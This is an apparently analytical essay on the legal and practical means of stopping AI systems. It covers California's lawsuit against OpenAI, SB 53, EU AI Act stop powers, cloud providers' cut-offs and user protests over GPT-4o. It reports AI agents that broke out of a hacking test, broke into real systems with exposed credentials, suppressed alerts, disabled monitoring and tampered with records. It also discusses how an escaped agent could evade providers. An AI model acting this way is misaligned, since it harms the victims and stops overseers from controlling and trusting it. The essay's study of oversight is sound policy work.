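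OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint has some merit, because Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during tests, but it is a weak defence to the charge that OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and let the test run.

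### Eighty incidents and nineteen

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune counted 19 cases of agents misbehaving that the company had published by October 16. If both figures cover the same kind of incident, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but the number alone does not show how many of the others were serious. The count of incidents and the count of published cases may also not measure the same thing. A loss of control could be a brief episode that harmed nobody, and one published case could cover several of them. OpenAI may also have found more incidents after mid-October.

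The state says it could not find out because OpenAI withheld the details. Bonta's office served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, on September 30, and the complaint alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". The state says it received only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

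The delay does not prove obstruction, since companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena and only 47 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. A judge can now examine the dispute and order OpenAI to hand over more. Independent evaluators such as METR cannot get such an order, so a lawsuit is a useful source of evidence even if the state eventually loses.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, which may discourage other developers from publishing theirs. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Bonta also cites OpenAI research, published a month later, that found more capable models are harder to supervise.

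### What a California court could order

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend far more on how the court counts violations than on that rate. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. That is about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in late November, according to The Wall Street Journal. But California courts have sometimes counted every person who received a misleading statement, and a million such people would bring the total to $5 billion.

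The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices it is suing over. Those profits would be hard to calculate because the main model in the attack was never on sale.

The more serious threat is probably an injunction, a court order dictating how OpenAI runs its tests. In *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, theinnovationattorney made a similar argument about an earlier inquiry by 42 states into ChatGPT's effects on users. An order to change the product, or how OpenAI trains it, would affect a business that investors were being asked to value at up to $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that the states' subpoena arrived while OpenAI was preparing to go public. A company in that position may worry more about an open-ended legal dispute than about the likely penalty.

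There is little sign so far that the investigation slowed OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1, the day after Bonta served the subpoena. An injunction might do more, but a judge would need someone with access to OpenAI's systems to check that the company obeyed it.

### What SB 53 requires developers to report

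California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions doubts about whether state laws are equipped for events like the July attack, and SB 53's definitions support those doubts.

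Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A third category, catastrophic harm, requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents tampered with some of their records, but the behaviour must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. The law also excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply, but a company that preferred not to report could argue that it does.

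When an incident qualifies, the developer has to report little more than the date, the reason it qualifies and a "short and plain" description. The Office of Emergency Services cannot use SB 53 to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

One provision of SB 53 is more promising for oversight because it applies the same penalty when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If the framework said a safety committee's order to halt a model was final, a manager who ignored the order would expose the company to that penalty. But the state would have to find out, and the law does not clearly require a developer to report an ignored order.

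California's governor has asked for proposals to improve the reporting rules. LawAI suggests making certain events reportable even if no one is hurt, including an attack a model carries out on its own and a model's escape from its developer's controls. Either rule would have covered what happened in July. LawAI also wants the state to be able to compel records and testimony, and developers to keep evidence for five years. Its most valuable proposal may be to require reasonable ways of detecting incidents, because a reporting deadline does little good if a company hasn't noticed the incident. Anthropic overlooked one of its own for about seven months.

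### Why no regulator can press the EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a "high-risk" AI system, such as one used for hiring or in a medical device, be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. The company that supplies the system must build this in. The organisation using it assigns people to press the button and must suspend use when the system presents a serious risk.

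No public authority can press the stop button. The Act largely follows European product safety law, in which officials decide whether a product may be sold and leave its operation to the buyer. Perez finds that the Act barely connects the stop button with regulators' powers over the market. If a high-risk system breaks the rules, a national authority can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling systems that customers already have, so it may eventually stop a running system, but someone other than the authority has to carry it out.

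There is a reasonable case for letting users decide when to switch off an AI system. Hospital staff, unlike an official in another city, know whether they can safely switch off a system during a procedure. But this arrangement works badly if the hospital depends on the system and keeps it running despite a known fault.

Article 14 does not cover general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, unless somebody builds them into a high-risk system. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Perez found no other binding stop provision in the laws he examined that applies directly to such a model. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model if they themselves judge its risks to be unacceptable.

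### Models that never reached the market

A power to withdraw models from the market is of little use against a model that is not on the market, such as the research model in the July attack. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, the day after the agents first reached the internet.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this meant the law didn't cover tests like OpenAI's. But LawAI points out that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attack. LawAI also cites authors who think a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, even if enforcement has to wait until launch.

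The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents reached real computers, but the company had not planned that, and no court has decided whether an accident counts as such testing. The exemption looks like a poor defence for Sol, which was about to go on sale, and a much better one for the research model. If the lawyers are right about the research model, the Commission could have no power over the most dangerous tests, for which developers often remove safeguards.

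The same uncertainty affects what developers must report to the Commission. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents", but it defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. Damage to property seems to mean physical damage. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

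OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. It did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported its agents' June breach of an Australian government health portal.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Nearly five months after the attack, these investigations would only begin to determine whether either company had broken the law.

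### What a fine of 3 percent can deter

A developer that ignores an order under Article 93 faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million is the higher figure only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Above that threshold, the maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue, however large the developer. For OpenAI, with revenue of $50 billion a year, that is $1.5 billion.

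Whether that would deter a company depends on how much obeying the order would cost it. Suppose that OpenAI earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, or about $27 million a day, and that the Commission told it to withdraw its main model there. The maximum fine would equal about 55 days of those sales. If OpenAI put the chance of that fine at only 40 percent, the expected loss would be about $600 million, or 22 days of sales. Discovery of a refusal would be almost certain, as it was with Fable.

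The calculation exaggerates the gain from defiance, because revenue is not profit and the model costs a lot to run. A company that openly defied the Commission would also alarm its European customers, many of whom have regulators of their own to satisfy, and probably its investors. But when the order is to leave the European market, the threat of losing that market is no extra deterrent, so only the fine and these side effects discourage defiance.

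Fines should therefore work best when obeying costs the developer little. A developer will probably add monitoring or delay a test by a week to avoid losing $1.5 billion. It has much less reason to give up its best-selling model, especially if a rival would take its customers. The penalties in SB 53 are so small that they give a developer little reason to accept even a short delay, unless the court finds many violations or the publicity hurts the company.

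### Seven binding laws out of forty instruments

Perez's findings on the EU come from his survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and those seven vary widely.

| Law | Who can act | When | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The system's users; regulators can order a withdrawal | Risk or breach of the rules | A running system, or its sale |
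| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | A running system |
| South Korea's informatization law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | A running system |
| South Korea's AI law | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach of safety duties | The practice that breaks the law |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct it | Content or a service |
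| China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI | Providers and regulators | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections | A service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | That licensee's use |

Only the laws of the EU, Vietnam and South Korea provide a way to stop a system in operation. Vietnam's law gives state agencies this power most clearly. In South Korea, any of dozens of agency heads could demand an emergency shutdown, but no institution exists to organise one. China's rules mainly control information, and California's would leave a dangerous model running for every other customer.

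Most of the rest are advisory or do not mention stopping a system. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed in September 2026. It recommends audits and internal controls but does not mention stopping a system.

The survey understates what governments can do because it leaves out general laws. The Commerce Department took two models offline with export controls, and California is suing OpenAI under a nuisance law. Courts also stopped AI systems in 41 of the 1,213 incidents in Perez's study of AI harm, including the suspension of facial recognition in São Paulo's metro and an Italian ruling against the algorithm that the delivery company Deliveroo used to rank its riders.

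An organisation ran these tools and could switch them off when a judge told it to. AI agents may be different. In Perez's study, there was usually no technical means of stopping the system, but only six of the 30 cases behind that finding involved software agents, and most of the others involved cars and robots. The finding still suggests that new legal powers would achieve little against an agent unless regulators also made developers build and test a way to stop it.

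### Influence over regulators

Companies can weaken a regulator before it opens a case by influencing the law it will enforce. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which became law a year later, contains no such requirement. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047, so the companies' objections were only part of the reason it failed.

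The industry has since put far more money into politics. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted lighter regulation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's counterpart to SB 53. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stricter rules. That may balance the debate, but it also means developers are funding both sides. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, put the digital industry's lobbying spending in Brussels at €151 million a year in 2025.

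Spending on this scale does not always succeed. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. California Attorney General Bonta wrote letters opposing the ban, according to a press release from his office. The Senate rejected it that July by 99 votes to 1. If the ban had passed, companies would have had much less to fear from SB 53.

Supporters of regulation have also felt pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI demanded private communications about SB 53 from people at Encode and The Midas Project, two groups that had backed the bill. OpenAI said it was gathering evidence for its case against Elon Musk and wanted to know who funded its critics. The groups called it intimidation. Whatever the motive, a small nonprofit that has to hire lawyers has less time to inform legislators.

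Staff also move between governments and developers. An official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid a bitter fight with it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), joined Anthropic in 2025. Her move alone is not evidence of favouritism, since governments need people who understand these models, and most of those people have worked for a developer or could easily do so.

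Regulators' most serious weakness may be that they depend on the company for facts, which affects even a regulator that nobody has lobbied. California knows of more than 80 losses of control because OpenAI counted them. If OpenAI missed some or used a narrow definition, Bonta's office would have trouble finding out. A regulator could reduce this dependence by hiring its own technical staff and talking to victims such as Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still hold the full records.

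Bonta also has an awkward history with OpenAI. In 2025 he helped clear its restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Economic Security Project reports that a coalition of more than 60 California groups wants him to revisit that agreement. If the committee failed, critics can ask why he relied on it. He is also responsible for protecting the foundation's charitable assets, which the coalition values at no less than $180 billion, and a very large penalty would reduce them. His decision to sue suggests that neither concern controls his decisions, although they could affect the settlement he accepts.

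### Many regulators at once

A company that wins over one regulator still has to deal with the others. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 15 states wrote to demand answers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Bird is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, so a friendly administration in Washington or a donation to one party would not have satisfied both. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the group thought OpenAI might have broken state and federal consumer protection and data privacy laws.

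Private plaintiffs can also sue. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit has brought its own case in California over the attack. That case might continue even if Bonta settled on weak terms.

However, OpenAI faces less pressure to control its agents than one might expect from the number of lawsuits. Florida's suit, described in Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, as do the suits from the eight states that sued in October. OpenAI could settle all of these by changing ChatGPT without changing how it tests unreleased models. Regulators pursuing different complaints may also give a company conflicting instructions, or each may assume that another will handle the hardest case.

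Regulators are more useful when they compare evidence. LawAI notes that the EU AI Act lets European officials share incident reports with their American counterparts. California can pass the reports it receives to the federal government and, arguably, to other states. If these channels worked well, a developer that reported 80 incidents to California and one to the EU would have to explain the difference.

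## Compute and cloud providers: Microsoft's 2025 cut-off of an Israeli military unit

A regulator can order a company to stop an AI system but relies on somebody else to switch it off, whereas the companies that rent out computing power could do that themselves. The most advanced models need thousands of specialised processors, and a few firms, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own much of the supply. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

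Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, not another body's oversight decision. But the customer was powerful and wanted to keep using the services, so the case is a fair test of what a provider can find out about a customer's use and how far it will go to stop it.

### The phone calls in the Netherlands

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was storing intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) describes a system that collected millions of calls a day made by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The military also transcribed and translated calls and messages and checked them against its AI systems for choosing airstrike targets, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance*. Internal Microsoft data helped the reporters link several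 Azure subscriptions to the military's Unit 8200.

Microsoft had already commissioned an outside review of its work for the Israeli military that year, after press reports in January. It said the review had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI products to harm people in Gaza, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nine days after the August article, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm. It said its standard terms prohibited this kind of surveillance.

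In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the reviewers had read the company's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, but had not opened anything the customer had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but not what was in the files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get.

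Microsoft presumably had much the same billing records during the first review, but they only became useful after journalists told the company what to look for.

Employees had been pressing Microsoft as well. Less than a month before the cut-off, members of the protest group No Azure for Apartheid held a sit-in inside Smith's office. The group claimed some of the credit, though its influence is hard to separate from that of the press. It also complained, in a Verge report reposted by TechYes, that Microsoft had disabled only a few services for one unit and kept most of its contract with the military. Smith confirmed that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, so the decision probably cost the company little.

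The cut-off may not have hurt Unit 8200 much either. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Military officials told Israeli news outlets that the unit had expected the cut-off and backed up its data, as Lawfare notes. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but the data was safe in both accounts.

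The cut-off mostly failed to incapacitate the unit. It may have done more to deter other customers, who now know that Microsoft will sometimes act against a government, but they have also learned to keep a backup with another provider.

### Four jobs for a compute provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments give compute providers duties similar to those of banks, which have to check who their customers are, keep records and block some payments. The duties would apply to providers' dealings with companies that develop or run the most advanced AI. The paper described four roles for providers, and Microsoft played a version of each in 2025.

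| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues | Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects data centres and customers' models from theft | Adequate against opportunists, but not against expert, well-funded attackers | Kept the ministry's files private, even from its own reviewers |
| Record-keeper | Keeps records of who used how much computing power | Highly feasible, and already common | Had records of storage and AI use |
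| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and the kind of work they run | Likely feasible for identities and large jobs, but not for details of code or data | Relied on journalists for what the files contained |
| Enforcer | Restricts or ends access | Highly feasible for an account, but not for a single model | Disabled selected subscriptions |

A provider can easily close an account, but it cannot identify one misbehaving model among everything a customer runs without inspecting the customer's code or data. If a regulator asked it to halt one agent, it might have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off all of the customer's services. Microsoft avoided this choice because the services it wanted to stop were in separate subscriptions. A developer could make its riskiest agents easier for a provider to halt by running them in separate accounts.

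Heim and colleagues also wanted to separate finding violations from punishing them. A provider could then act on information from law enforcement, for instance, without having to discover the violation itself. This is promising for oversight because a regulator or a developer's safety committee could tell the provider what its own records do not show.

### Customer checks in American law

The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order told officials to make American providers verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues suggested extending the checks to American companies that used computing power on the same scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no one had yet tested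 how reliable providers' reports would be when customers wanted to mislead them.

The customer checks US officials have adopted since then mostly concern China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters sell certain AI chips there under licence if the buyer screens its own customers and keeps unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their end users, Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. American law barred Chinese companies from buying certain chips, but they had been renting them in places such as Malaysia. The government wanted to stop them from getting around the export controls by renting, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues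 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (the export rules' measure of chip speed), or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to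 get a licence.

The rule is good evidence that a government can make compute providers find out whom they serve. It does little for human oversight, because its criterion is where a customer is headquartered. An American developer that ignored its own safety committee could keep renting as many processors as before.

The effect on Chinese developers will also give some idea of how much losing rented computing power hurts. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to overseas data centres entirely. That delay would be serious for the company, but losing access would not stop a model that Moonshot had already trained.

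### What a provider can see

A provider keeps billing records of which processors a customer uses and for how long, how the processors are connected, and how much power and network capacity they use. Ansari reports that software using such measurements identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested this software on customers who disguise their work.

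Even if a provider could tell with perfect accuracy which customers were running AI agents, it would still face the harder problem of knowing whether those agents were obeying their overseers. An agent fixing a customer's software can use the same processors in much the same way as one breaking into somebody else's.

Closer inspection would reveal more, but customers pay providers to keep their data private, and American law may protect that privacy against the government. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that the government would face constitutional problems if it used providers to access users' encrypted data or made them build ways to decrypt it. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work without revealing the rest. This would help honest developers show that they had obeyed an order, but a provider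 would still need a way to deal with a customer who refused to prove anything.

A cloud provider may notice little of what AI agents do on its platform. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents operated from a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online. The program ran code from anyone on the internet without requiring a login, so to Modal the agents would have looked like any other users of it. Modal says that the agents' code stayed within that customer's part of the system and that its own platform was not compromised.

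Identity checks would not have helped much. A source told Axios' *Scoop* that the program was connected to CyberGym, an earlier hacking test by the group that made the one the agents were taking. Modal declined to comment. If the source was right, checking who owned the account would have led to someone interested in testing AI models, not to OpenAI or its agents.

Modal could have shut the program down at once if it had known. But the models were running on OpenAI's processors, and only the code they had written was running on Modal's machines, so the agents would have looked for other machines to use. They had already used exposed passwords and keys to get into four accounts on four public services, as Nolan reported, and had turned one into a relay and another into data storage. They also used sites for sharing code snippets and taking screenshots, according to Claims Journal.

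A company hosting an escaped model could stop it, but might see only that its processors are busy. As in the attack on Hugging Face, the company that has the evidence may have no access to the model.

### Models beyond a provider's reach

Unit 8200 could take its data elsewhere, and a developer can do the same with a model. Ansari notes that a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among several others, perhaps in different countries. Each would see only a fraction of the work, which also makes training harder to recognise.

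Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own large data centres, so no outside provider can cut them off. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to computing power that a company supplies to itself. That closes a legal loophole, but it leaves the company to report on and punish itself.

Downloadable models are even harder to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no provider can recall it. The November chip rule also formally removed an export control on certain model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in its last days, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

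In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that rules on computing power focus too much on training. The EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 both set thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, but not for the computing power used to run it. Models can now do more by working on a problem for longer, and developers can make quite capable models that are small enough for consumer hardware. An agent that copied itself onto a few stolen accounts would use far too little computing power to reach either threshold.

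Ansari also examined twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models while they run and found that fifteen could rely on technology already in commercial use. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a capable government that didn't. Cloud providers could therefore help a developer contain its own runaway agent, since both would want it stopped, but they would struggle against a developer that was hiding the agent from them.

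### A mistaken suspension

Cloud companies can act very fast. On May 19, 2026, an automated Google Cloud process accidentally suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. According to *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), the process also affected many other accounts, and Google contacted none of the customers beforehand.

Railway regained access to its account about nine minutes after the suspension time in its report. The report's timeline is slightly inconsistent, since it puts the first failures ten minutes before the suspension that caused them. Railway's service was down for about eight hours because its disks, computers and network connections all had to be restored separately. Railway also ran some customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware. These machines kept running, but nobody could reach them because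 the system that directed traffic to them was on Google's cloud.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Google had not publicly explained the suspension. Railway's customers had done nothing wrong and, as far as anyone has shown, neither had Railway. Far more people depend on a large AI developer, so suspending one by mistake could do much more damage. A sensible provider would want strong evidence first, and gathering it takes time that an overseer may not have if an agent is attacking other companies.

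A mistaken suspension also weakens the provider's power over the customer. Railway has decided to remove Google Cloud from the most critical parts of its system and keep it only as a backup. If Google later had a good reason to suspend Railway, doing so would disrupt Railway less than the suspension in May did.

Providers could reduce both problems by taking smaller steps. Heim and colleagues mention slowing a customer's work, reducing the customer's resources, or turning off only the job that raised concern. For a suspected rogue agent, a provider might block outgoing connections for an hour while somebody phones the developer. If the suspicion was wrong, the customer would lose an hour instead of a night, and the machines would still be running.

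### Cutting off the largest customer

Microsoft gave up a small part of one contract in 2025. A provider that suspended OpenAI or Anthropic would risk far more, because the biggest cloud companies invest in these developers as well as supplying them.

Microsoft owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI, and the two companies announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Azure. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google owned about 14 percent of it in early 2025, according to court filings obtained by The New York Times.

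Developers have since promised to spend far more. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing that Fortune described in November 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of Anthropic's third quarter, when it took in $17 billion. Its suppliers need Anthropic to keep growing, because otherwise it will not be able to pay them. A supplier that cut Anthropic off for long could lose those payments and part of the value of its shares, and have a data centre full of idle processors.

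A provider with financial ties to a customer may still report problems to the government. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026. But the government made the decision, and passing on information is much easier for a supplier than cutting off a customer on its own authority. When OpenAI's board needed support in 2023, Microsoft instead offered jobs to the people defying the board.

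Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own models, so they compete with some of the AI developers they supply. If Google suspended Anthropic over a safety problem, Anthropic could plausibly say that Google was using safety as an excuse to hurt a rival, and outsiders would have trouble judging who was right. By 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Britain had begun looking into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, which gives providers another reason to be careful.

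Losing one provider also might not stop a developer. If it rented equally from four companies and one cut it off, it would lose a quarter of its capacity until it found a replacement. Anthropic mainly blamed its third-quarter operating loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, so extra capacity seems to be available to customers willing to pay for it. A developer could therefore expect a cut-off to be unlikely and survivable. In the deterrence inequality, *q* is low, and *s* is smaller than the developer's dependence on computing power would suggest.

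### A duty to act

The law could change this calculation by requiring every provider to suspend a customer when a court or regulator orders it. A provider would then not have to decide for itself whether an agent was out of control, and could truthfully tell its customer that it had no choice. The customer could not switch to a more lenient competitor, at least within the same jurisdiction.

The penalty for refusing would have to be large, but perhaps not impossibly large. If providers faced the same maximum fine as developers under the EU AI Act, 3 percent of annual turnover, Microsoft could be fined roughly $8.5 billion, based on revenue of about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year. If OpenAI spent its $250 billion on Azure evenly over ten years, a one-week suspension would cost Microsoft about $480 million in sales, much less than the fine. But the fine would be far too small if Microsoft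 expected to lose OpenAI permanently, and the fall in the value of its stake could add a great deal to the loss.

Legal immunity would protect a provider from claims for lost business that it could face after suspending a customer by mistake, which would make it more willing to act on uncertain evidence. American banks already have this kind of protection when they report suspicious transactions. Immunity would probably make the most difference with small and medium-sized customers, where the risk of a lawsuit may be the main reason a provider hesitates. It would do little to make a provider suspend OpenAI or Anthropic, because it would not replace the lost revenue or protect the value of the provider's shares in those companies.

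Complete immunity would also remove a reason for providers to be careful. After the Railway suspension, it would be unwise to protect a provider whose automated system shut down many accounts without a human check. Immunity could cover only providers that carry out a valid order, or that act in a real emergency and promptly restore the service if they were wrong.

Any such duty would give officials another way to stop a company they disliked. The government that took Fable 5 offline in June could have sent its order to Amazon and Google instead, and they would have had less reason than Anthropic to contest it. Quick review by a judge would reduce this risk, as it would for orders sent to developers.

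Developers and providers could arrange something similar by contract, without a new law. A developer could give its provider a list of people who may order a suspension, such as the members of its board's safety committee, and the provider would agree to follow their orders even if the chief executive objected. The provider would not need to inspect anything, and the committee would not depend entirely on the company's own staff to carry out its decision. But the developer's managers would normally negotiate the contract, so the clause would offer little protection unless the committee had to approve any change to it.

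## Users: the protest that brought back GPT-4o

Cloud companies avoid cutting off OpenAI or Anthropic because they need those developers to keep growing, and that growth depends on people and businesses paying to use the models. Users could therefore seriously harm a developer by leaving. They are also the closest thing AI has to the voters who protect a court, since there are hundreds of millions of them and each has very little power alone. But when OpenAI removed a model called GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested and persuaded the company to bring it back.

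OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o was a product decision to replace an old model with a new one, so the protesters did not overturn a safety decision. But a safety team that withdrew a popular model could expect much the same reaction, because the same users would be losing the same thing.

### Two removals, six months apart

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 an update made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update. On August 7 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users.

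People began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within a day. But only paying subscribers got the model back, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that August. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Others objected mainly to having no say, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are evidence of what committed protesters thought, not of what most ChatGPT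 users wanted.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in two weeks, and it did so on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity, because people who didn't pay had been unable to choose it since August. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, so 0.1 percent could mean several hundred thousand people.

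The second protest was larger than the first, but OpenAI still retired GPT-4o in February. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August and March, and the busiest days fell around the retirement.

The number of protesters therefore does not explain why the first protest worked and the second failed. In August OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o without warning, and paying customers had no substitute they liked. By February its newer models had adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and almost everyone had switched to them. An overseer who had to withdraw a popular model could also give notice and offer a replacement first. But OpenAI took six months to do this, and a safety team may have only days to withdraw a dangerous model.

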